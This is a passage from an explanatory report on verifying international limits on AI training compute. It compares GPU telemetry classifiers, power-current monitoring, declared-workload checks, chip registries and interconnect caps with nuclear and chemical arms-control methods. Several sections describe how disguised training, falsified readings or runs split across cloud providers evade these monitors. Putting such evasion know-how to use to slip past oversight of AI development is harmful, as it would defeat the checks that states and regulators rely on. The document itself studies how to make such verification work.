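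In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting something else. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how capable their models may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

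perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one.

Chip readings would be little help in enforcing such a limit. The monitor would need the model itself, an agreed text to test it on, and some assurance that the company had no stronger model elsewhere. An advantage of a capability limit is that it would still apply if better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer operations. But nobody knows a model's perplexity before training it. A company can estimate FLOP beforehand, and a monitor can, in principle, notice an undeclared run.

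### The innocent background

Most computing in a large data centre would remain legal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research lists physics simulations, graphics rendering and inference as harmless uses that its agreement would not restrict. Monitors would also encounter cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle chips and many training jobs too small to matter.

Inference is the hardest of these to tell from training because the two share much of their arithmetic. In training, a model first processes some text (the forward pass). The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, but it has two phases that load a chip differently. While the model reads a prompt, the chip is busy with arithmetic, much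 as in training. While the model writes the answer one token at a time, the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

A simple measure is therefore not enough to tell training from other computing. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on one type of chip and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of data moved. For 101 of them (35 percent), the figure was within the range for training. Reading prompts was among the closest matches.

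Small training jobs pose a different problem, since a chip doing its share of a prohibited run behaves like a chip fine-tuning a modest model for a hospital, and the two jobs differ only in scale. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumed but realistic figure), a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. Besides evidence that a single chip is training, a monitor therefore needs to know how many chips are working on the same model and for how long.

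### Nine readings, once a second

The most extensive public test of workload classification, which means inferring from outside measurements what kind of computation a chip is doing, is Rahman and Tajdari's study of June 2026. Rahman works at MIRI, so the study comes from an institute whose own proposal depends on the answer. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already produce:

- how busy the processor and the memory are, and how much memory is in use;
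- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the amount of data going into and out of the chip.

The readings were recorded once a second, which does not noticeably slow the chip. They contain nothing about the model's weights or the user's data, which is important when companies worry about exposing their secrets. OPCW inspectors use restricted software at chemical plants to protect companies' secrets too.

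The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image recognition, language models of up to 70 billion weights; 421 of the runs were disguised |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, image generation, speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | 65 scientific computing, 36 mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous |

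The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classified each window. The version they would deploy first determines whether the work is AI, for which the amount of memory and power used is a good guide. If it is, the program then distinguishes training from other AI work by patterns over time, ignoring absolute levels. This makes it less dependent on the size of the particular models used to build it.

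The results on runs that the program had not seen were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Training windows flagged (recall) | 98.9% |
| Other windows wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 3.06% |
| Flagged windows that really were training (precision) | 97.4% |

These results evidently include disguised runs, although the paper presents them as results for undisguised work. They cover 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 were undisguised. Shortening the window to five seconds hardly reduced the accuracy.

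The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers left one model of GPU out of the data used to build the classifier and then tested it on that model, it classified at least 99.4 percent of ordinary work correctly. But a classifier built from a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips. Seismologists' neural networks similarly lost accuracy outside the regions that supplied their data. The problem is easier to fix for GPUs, because researchers can rent different ones to collect more data but can't arrange nuclear explosions in a new region.

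The researchers then tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds, improving it after each. To simulate a violator using a new disguise, they tested the classifier on each family of disguises after building it using only the others. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs that used several GPUs together, partly because chips that train one model have to exchange data in distinctive patterns. The detection rate for some unseen disguises on single GPUs fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader knew how the classifier worked.

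The multi-GPU result is more relevant to a ban on huge runs, because nobody could carry out such a run on one chip. But these detection rates are given without the matching false alarm rates. A classifier can catch more disguised training simply by flagging more workloads of every kind, so detection rates alone don't measure how well it distinguishes training from permitted computing.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that evasion has a physical limit, because training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference and no disguise can remove the backward pass. This is true, but a monitor who measures only energy does not know how many tokens were processed. An inference service that handled three times as much text as a training run would use about the same amount of energy. The argument is much stronger if the operator must declare how much text it processed and the monitor can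 check the declaration.

### From 97 percent to 3 percent

The 97.4 percent precision depends on how common training was in this test, where it made up 62 percent of the runs. (Working backwards from the published rates, it made up about 54 percent of the windows.) In a real data centre under a ban, nearly all the chips would be doing something legal, so a flagged chip would be less likely to be training than the 97.4 percent figure suggests.

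Suppose one monitored chip in 1,000 is being used for illicit training, and the error rates for windows also apply to chips. Among 100,000 chips, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 used illicitly and about 3,060 of the others. Only about 3 percent of the flags would be correct.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the published rates describe 30-second windows and a monitor would watch a chip for far longer. At a false positive rate of 3.06 percent, a chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags over the 2,880 windows in a day, so a sensible monitor would not react to a single flag. If the errors were random, a rule such as "flag a chip only if more than half of an hour's windows look like training" would remove almost all false flags.

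But the errors are probably not random. If 3 percent of windows look like training because some lawful program always resembles training, a chip running that program will be flagged in every window, and waiting longer will not clear it. The errors in estimates of Soviet test yields were not random either. Rahman and Tajdari do not break the false positives down by type of work, so their figures do not show how much waiting longer would help.

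Looking at whole clusters should help more. A prohibited run would make thousands of chips look like they were training at the same time for weeks, while random errors would be scattered across the building. A large cluster that only reads long documents for customers would still be hard to classify, because every chip in it might resemble training for the same innocent reason.

The classifier gives each window a probability of training, and the threshold for raising an alarm is adjustable. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low threshold, to miss as little as possible, and a cloud company to choose a high one, to avoid offending customers. This is Ericsson's division of labour again, except that two institutions with opposite interests might be running the same classifier.

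### How far the test resembles a data centre

No computer in the study had more than eight GPUs, while a frontier run may use tens of thousands across many connected machines. The researchers expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. This is plausible, but nobody has published labelled readings from a frontier run that could test it.

Rahman and Tajdari tested permitted computing less thoroughly than prohibited training. They acknowledge that they did not test data processing, predictive analytics, or inference for many users at once, which is how commercial chatbots run. A false positive rate measured without this last workload, the most common look-alike, could be much too low, or too high, if serving many users produces a steadier pattern than the single jobs they tested. They also tested only NVIDIA chips, not those of Google, Amazon, AMD or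 Huawei.

More basically, the readings must be genuine. Whoever controls the machine also controls the software that reports them. A cloud customer usually cannot alter the readings, so the method could already help a cloud company check its customers, but the owner of a data centre could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that using the method to check an owner would require a tamper-resistant way of taking the readings, a signed channel for sending them, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Engineers have yet to build these other parts of the system, and the 98.2 percent accuracy is for the classifier alone.

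### Chips that the monitor does not trust

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that both the GPU and its host computer may report false information. Their monitor sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work. In one experiment, a small language model running on the same chip delayed the answers somewhat, and a larger one delayed them more.

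Another test stores a large block of random data in the chip's fast memory, then requires calculations that use the data at unpredictable times. A slow reply suggests that someone has moved the data out of that memory, perhaps to make room for something else.

These tests show how busy a chip is or whether its memory is free, but not whether the other work is training. Both language models in the experiment were doing inference. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proof. The continuous puzzles also use a good deal of power. Their method could help check a claim that a chip is switched off or reserved for one task, but it can't replace a classifier.

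WAVE, a system published by Xu and colleagues in 2026, uses much more detailed counters inside the GPU. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. That is too slow for continuous monitoring but might be tolerable for an occasional inspection. WAVE's accuracy is not directly comparable with the 98.2 percent, which is for recognising training rather than telling types of inference apart.

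A monitor can also measure the current flowing into a chip instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It identified training mainly by the brief drop in current when the weights are updated.

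The researchers also tested four kinds of disguise, each with a classifier that had been given examples of only the other three. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the AI training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An additional rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an evader would need more chips or more time, and both make a run easier to notice in other ways.

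But hardening a classifier against disguises can also cause more false alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The one not hardened against disguises flagged only 2.4 percent of windows in which a model was reading prompts, but it completely missed one kind of hidden training. The hardened one caught that training but flagged every prompt-reading window. Kimpson used a much smaller model than Gargiulo and Kulp had, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, this is about as clear a case as the field has of a classifier that misses less but raises more false alarms, and its published accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

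### Checking a declaration instead

Kimpson's own method looks for departures from a chip's declared work instead of trying to recognise training. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the monitor records the current while the chip does exactly that. Later, the monitor flags whatever looks different. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold so that it would flag 5 percent of their windows. An alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

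In the main test, the method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate would be excellent for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day. The true rate may well be lower or higher, because the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of the 8.8 and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms during that half-hour, which Kimpson calculates is compatible with a rate of up to about six an hour.

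An alarm from this method indicates that a computation was undeclared, but not that it was AI training. Undeclared non-AI test programs, such as plain matrix multiplication, kept the alarm on almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate.

The monitor needs good reference recordings. With a reference recorded on a single day, it flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days, so the reference has to cover several days. In one trial, a badly assembled reference made the monitor miss all 188 episodes it should have caught. It raised no alarms on declared work either, so the results looked the same as if the operator had complied. Kimpson therefore advises occasionally running known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works, and choosing examples that closely resemble the lawful work, since an alarm that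 catches an obvious example can still miss a subtle one. The OPCW similarly tests its laboratories with prepared samples.

A single meter on a whole building's power supply would be far simpler to install. The thousands of chips training one model all compute and then exchange results at the same time, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this power signal with small training jobs and fine-tuning in the background. Their method detected at least 96 percent of large undisguised runs from five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they tried hid the training in up to 73 percent of such recordings. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small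 experiments, the disguise also roughly doubled or more than tripled the computing needed for training.

All of this is simulated, including the inference behaviour the method has to reject. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off.

| Study | What the monitor measures | What the test covered | An alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
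| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip itself | 1,404 runs on up to eight GPUs | Probably training |
| Monfared and colleagues | Time taken to answer puzzles | Single chips, with inference as the competing work | The chip is busy, or its memory is in use |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | Probably training |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip, compared with declared work | 23.4 hours of recordings | Undeclared work |
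| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a whole building | Simulation only | A rhythm like that of large-scale training |

Enforcing a FLOP limit requires knowing how many operations a run used, and none of these methods measures that. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), from the same researchers as the building-wide simulation, derives an upper bound on the hidden computing that a given power record would allow. Kimpson reports that this bound becomes much tighter once the monitor can repeat the declared work and measure how much power it needs.

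### Splitting a run among providers

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing a run among several cloud companies or accounts, so that no single part is large enough to report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a bank deposit to avoid the reports that banks must file on large ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could detect it if five conditions hold:

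- fewer than ten cloud companies have the equipment for frontier training;
- each of them records basic facts about every job, such as the number of chips, the duration and the network traffic;
- each verifies who its customers are;
- they report large jobs to one another or to a central body;
- the developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

A regulator with these records could add up one customer's jobs across companies and look for signs that the jobs belong together. Seferis and Fist point out that cloud companies already collect most of the information for billing and maintenance. The main gap is reporting it, which they consider more a political problem than a technical one because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate.

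They acknowledge that the case also depends on workload classification. Suppose a developer splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into ten equal parts. If each cloud company recognises training 98.9 percent of the time, the regulator will usually see all ten. If a disguise cuts this to 43 percent, the regulator will see about four, which total 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well within the limit. The regulator could investigate at a lower total, but that would draw in more innocent customers.

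Innocent look-alikes are likely to be common. A university or a drug company may run hundreds of separate training jobs in a year that together exceed the threshold, although no two contribute to the same model. To tell this from structuring, the regulator has to know whether the jobs passed weights or updates to one another. American and Soviet negotiators settled a similar question by counting nuclear explosions close together in place and time as one test. No such rule exists for training runs, and one based on time and place would not work, because the parts of a split run may be months and continents apart.

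The condition about time may offer less protection under a ban than under a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist would count a method as effectively safe if it made a secret run take three years or more, because the most advanced lawful models would have overtaken the result by then. That makes sense under a reporting rule, but under a ban lawful models might not advance much in three years, and a slow violator could still end up ahead.

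The condition about the number of companies may not hold either. MIRI summarises a simulation by Rahman in which a developer passed 10²⁶ FLOP without a large cloud company, using less than $4 billion of hardware in groups too small for regulators to track. "Likely feasible" is fair for customers who rent from the big cloud companies, provided that governments set up the reporting, but it does not extend to developers who own their chips.

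### When training contains inference

Every method that separates training from inference depends on the two being different activities, and reinforcement learning has made them less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment looks like conventional training.

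Generating attempts can take up most of the operations in a training run. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2 × N operations and training on it takes about 6 × N. If a developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, it accounts for about 77 percent (20 out of every 26). A classifier that correctly labelled each moment as training or inference would then attribute only 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a 10²⁶ FLOP run to training. Developers also often generate attempts on one group of chips and adjust the weights on another, for ordinary reasons of efficiency. In a run that kept one attempt in ten, most of the chips would then only do inference.

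The published tests provide little evidence of how well classifiers would perform. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs has no category for reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that, as training and inference converge, the distinction between them may stop being a reliable boundary for governance.

Part of the difficulty is legal. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators count all computation that contributes directly to updating the weights of a model that people go on to use, with specific exceptions. Attempts that a developer trains on would count under this rule, but it is less clear whether the nine out of ten that the developer throws away should. It is also unclear whether text that one model writes for another to learn from should count. Erben and colleagues also note that frequent updates make it hard to tell whether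 a company has trained a new model or only modified an old one.

Even a precise rule would be hard to check from outside. A chip generating answers to mathematics problems behaves the same whether the operator gives the answers to a student or uses them to train the model. Whether the rule covers the computation depends on how the operator later uses the output. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines violations by purpose, so compliance with it is hard to check for the same reason.

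MIRI describes research by Naci Cankaya showing that an auditor who knows the details of an operator's set-up can rerun a model's computation and reproduce its output exactly, even on different hardware. An auditor could use this to confirm that a chip ran the declared model on the declared input, but would still have to track what happened to the output to find out whether the operator later used it for training.

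Some gains in capability involve no training. Many recent models do better when they are allowed to reason for longer before answering, which is pure inference. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between training compute and capability has weakened. A monitor could therefore classify every chip correctly and verify full compliance with a FLOP limit while the systems in use became considerably more capable. A capability limit like the one OpenAI proposes would cover such gains if the test measured the model as people use it. Perplexity does not obviously do this, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, not what it can work out when given time to reason.

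## Which arms control methods carry over to AI training runs

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed half a century of nuclear agreements to judge whether states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI training. Baker concluded with "qualified optimism" that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones states have already handled. Like most such work, the study compares whole inspection systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found no perfect match. Comparing individual methods is more revealing, though many of the matches rest on judgement rather than published findings.

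### Physical differences that may not last

Seismic methods for telling explosions from earthquakes keep working because the physics behind them is fixed and earthquakes do not change in response to detection methods. The closest AI counterpart is classifying chips' workloads by their power draw and other readings, which relies on the backward pass that only training needs.

That difference is less stable because, although the arithmetic of training changes slowly, permitted workloads change every year as companies adopt new chips and new ways of serving customers. Seismologists can still use a recording made in 1968, but a classifier built on data from last year's chatbots may misclassify this year's.

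*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. This objection is strong for rules about how a model behaves but weaker for a limit on computing, because chips, heat and electricity can all be measured.

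Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would struggle to catch a well-resourced state from power draw and similar readings alone. They think this might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly labelled examples.

### Calibration and independent sensors

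The 1988 joint experiment gave American analysts an explosion of known yield at Semipalatinsk that they could use to correct their yield formula. AI monitors can calibrate far more easily, because an operator can repeat a declared workload as often as they like. Kimpson's reference recordings took days and didn't require years of negotiation.

Seismologists could calibrate their methods on hundreds of known nuclear explosions, but there is no archive of prohibited training runs, because no treaty prohibits any. Researchers have had to devise their own test violations, so the published detection rates are for disguises that those researchers thought of.

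Test-ban monitors also combine instruments that fail for different reasons, such as seismometers and detectors of radioactive gas. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of monitoring for AI:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
- whistleblower programmes;
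- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The six layers are described as largely independent, and each full layer should be able to verify compliance without the others. If three layers each catch a violation half the time and their failures are unrelated, at least one will catch it 88 percent of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and much of intelligence work depend on somebody in the project talking, so a small and loyal team could defeat all three at once.

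Extra layers also bring more false alarms. If three independent layers each flag 5 percent of innocent operators, at least one layer will flag about 14 percent of them.

The verification layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. An early agreement would therefore depend mainly on the layers that rely on people, which are also the most likely to fail together.

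### Limits that have to keep moving

Inspectors use the chemical schedules and their tonnage thresholds to decide which plants to visit, and they would use a FLOP limit in the same way to decide which training runs to inspect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Four of them would ban training runs above a compute limit, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

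MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the lowest threshold. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

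A quantity makes a good threshold if a given amount of it stays equally dangerous over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a FLOP limit has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues propose letting the parties change the thresholds and restricting research into better algorithms. A FLOP limit alone would not cover a dangerous training run below the limit, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons made from poisons it doesn't list.

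The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink with AI. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has used the same estimates of how quickly a state could turn plutonium into bomb components. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival AI powers whose stock of chips keeps growing. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. Two years later, it would need less than six months.

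As the response time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than one side gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed inputs, such as computing power that doubles every six months, so they are less reliable than the overall trend.

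### Checks that hide code and weights

Nuclear inspectors have found simpler ways to protect secrets than the OPCW's restricted software. Baker notes that inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons, counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.

Baker and colleagues describe a hardware feature called Confidential Computing that would let a monitor test a company's AI model without either side seeing the other's data. The test might output only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest running such tests in a data centre that both sides have checked.

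The chemical method carries over to AI in principle, but the trusted instrument it needs does not yet exist. Chemical inspections work because inspectors do the analysis themselves. In the AI version, the inspected party may own the chip that runs the test. Baker and colleagues think hackers could probably break current versions of Confidential Computing, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

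The restricted chemical library can make a doubtful match harder to resolve. A pass-or-fail test for AI training runs would arguably be worse, because an innocent company could not see why it had failed. Baker and colleagues suggest letting tests release more information when a finding is ambiguous, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm.

### Counting chips and accounting for their time

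Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution. Each has a serial number, so if a registry lists 1,000 chips and inspectors find 999, either a chip is missing or someone made a mistake. Baker describes how inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to chips and estimates that direct inspection costs would be roughly similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards. Tracking could begin at the factory, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and three companies make the fast memory they need.

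Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

A complete registry would show where the chips are but not what they have done. Compute accounting tries to fill that gap:

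unexplained computing = what the chips could have done − what the monitor has verified.

If the unexplained computation is too small for a prohibited run, the operator has complied. The calculation resembles that of material unaccounted for (MUF) at a nuclear plant and has the same weakness at large sites, where even a small unexplained percentage can exceed the limit. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A monitor who verified 99 percent of this would leave 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, 13 times the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose. To rule out a single run above that limit, the monitor could leave no more than 0.08 percent unexplained. With a limit of 10²⁷, more than three-quarters could go unexplained.

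Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise, so they aim only to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months. No one can later search for missing chip time the way workers at Tokai searched for missing plutonium, because unrecorded chip time leaves nothing to recover.

### Training records in place of particles

Training runs don't leave lasting traces like uranium particles, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed making chips create traces of their own.

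At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and record a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The developer would keep the copy and a "training transcript" containing the data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. Re-running parts of a transcript would show whether that training could have produced those weights.

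Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If n of the world's C chips take part in a run, inspectors need to check about 2.3 × C/n chips for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the n. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each several times faster than those of 2022, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A run spread over a year would occupy about 105 chips, so inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

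This encouraging figure depends heavily on the limit. By the same calculation, catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors, and twice that with today's 20 million chips. The method also guarantees its stated detection rate only for runs at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation.

The comparison with swipe samples is a judgement, and an imperfect one, because a snapshot exists only if the chip's software worked and nobody tampered with it. In that respect it is closer to the seals and cameras that inspectors install in advance. Shavit relies on physical inspection to reveal tampering. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing unrelated work, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until there is one. Inspectors with training records would therefore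 still need a way to classify workloads.

An honest record can also fail to match a second run, because computers may round numbers in a different order and hardware sometimes makes mistakes. For inference, Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make results repeatable and cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, 20 million chips running all year would produce about 5,000 errors. A single mismatch is therefore not grounds for an accusation, and Baker and colleagues advise repeating the calculation.

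### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these records helps if the chips are in a building that inspectors do not know about. The worst failures of nuclear safeguards also involved secret facilities. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the original safeguards missed. Iraq's programme, partly in buildings next to declared facilities, was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

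States then agreed to Additional Protocols, which give inspectors more access and information. Baker knows of no major failure under these stronger rules, though few states have tested them. The IAEA is also slow to check for undeclared material and activities. For 2021, it had not finished this evaluation for 60 of the 132 states with these protocols.

The signs of a secret data centre depend on its size, as Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions in the table show. The times are calculated for chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

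| Size in H100s | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, about 10 megawatts of power | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | The same on a much larger scale | 7 hours | 10 months |

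A satellite search that reliably finds sites with 10,000 or more chips would help much more in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP than one of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a developer could exceed the lower limit in under a year with equipment that fits in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. They warn that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think nobody could rule out a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner was actively hiding it.

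In power records, other large electricity users can look like AI training runs. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. There are more look-alikes at lower power levels, just as there are more small earthquakes than large ones. At 0.1 megawatts, the look-alikes include millions of ordinary businesses.

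*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding customs and financial records. Inspectors would have reason to investigate if a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres needed. The paper also proposes rewarding whistleblowers, as American securities regulators do. In one case, three insiders shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. A worker in a secret state project would face much greater danger and might have no way to reach an inspector.

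Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for the buildings that house them, because developers can increasingly spread training over several sites and few companies make the chips. This reasoning is sound for new chips. Once every new chip is tracked, a secret site can use only older ones, which will gradually matter less.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, a power that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used.

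### Limiting the connections between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Chips training one model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips running separate copies of a chatbot exchange little. Capping the data that passes between groups of chips could therefore block large training runs and still allow inference.

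*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a small prototype with four GPUs in two machines. Training sent roughly 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while a chatbot sent about 10 kilobytes a second, some 100,000 times less. The paper proposes a cap of 1 megabyte a second. Using a training method that communicates less often cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts still set off the alarm.

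The prototype also showed what would cause false alarms. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes a second at only one request every two seconds, so a busier service might exceed the cap. Loading a model onto the chips, which every lawful service has to do, did exceed it. With a hard cap, these false alarms would block or delay lawful work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or having a trusted server check the weights before they are loaded.

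The experiment was far smaller than a commercial data centre, and the operator could easily have falsified its software readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference and might fit under the cap. The cap also would not stop a model from training inside a single group of chips.

Arms control has a partial precedent for designing equipment to make monitoring easier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that a researcher named Hickey concluded from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that future agreements will need permitted and restricted AI systems that inspectors can tell apart. Engineers can build such differences into a data centre, which is probably the greatest advantage AI monitors have over seismologists, who must rely on the natural differences between earthquakes and explosions.

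### How hopeful the published assessments are

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were pessimistic and included rapid progress in algorithms and little loss of efficiency when developers spread training over many sites. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

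Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, given enough political will. Most of the technical methods need years of research, but they argue that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology. They still consider it difficult to rule out a large training run at a known data centre. Harack and colleagues disagree with them about timing, probably because Harack's group requires methods that would keep even military and intelligence work secret. Relying on inspectors also requires continued access, which a state can withdraw, as Iran has shown.

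Baker and colleagues say that states "could eventually" verify compliance but that engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the necessary technologies. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods and found none foolproof, but hoped that combining methods would make up for their individual weaknesses.

These assessments agree that years of preparation are needed, but they are not independent. Scher also co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage helped write both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. None of the four groups could point to a working system that had been tested against a determined state. Baker's nuclear history is somewhat encouraging, since the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, but it took the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to bring about the largest improvement in safeguards.

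### Who would judge an anomaly, and on what proof

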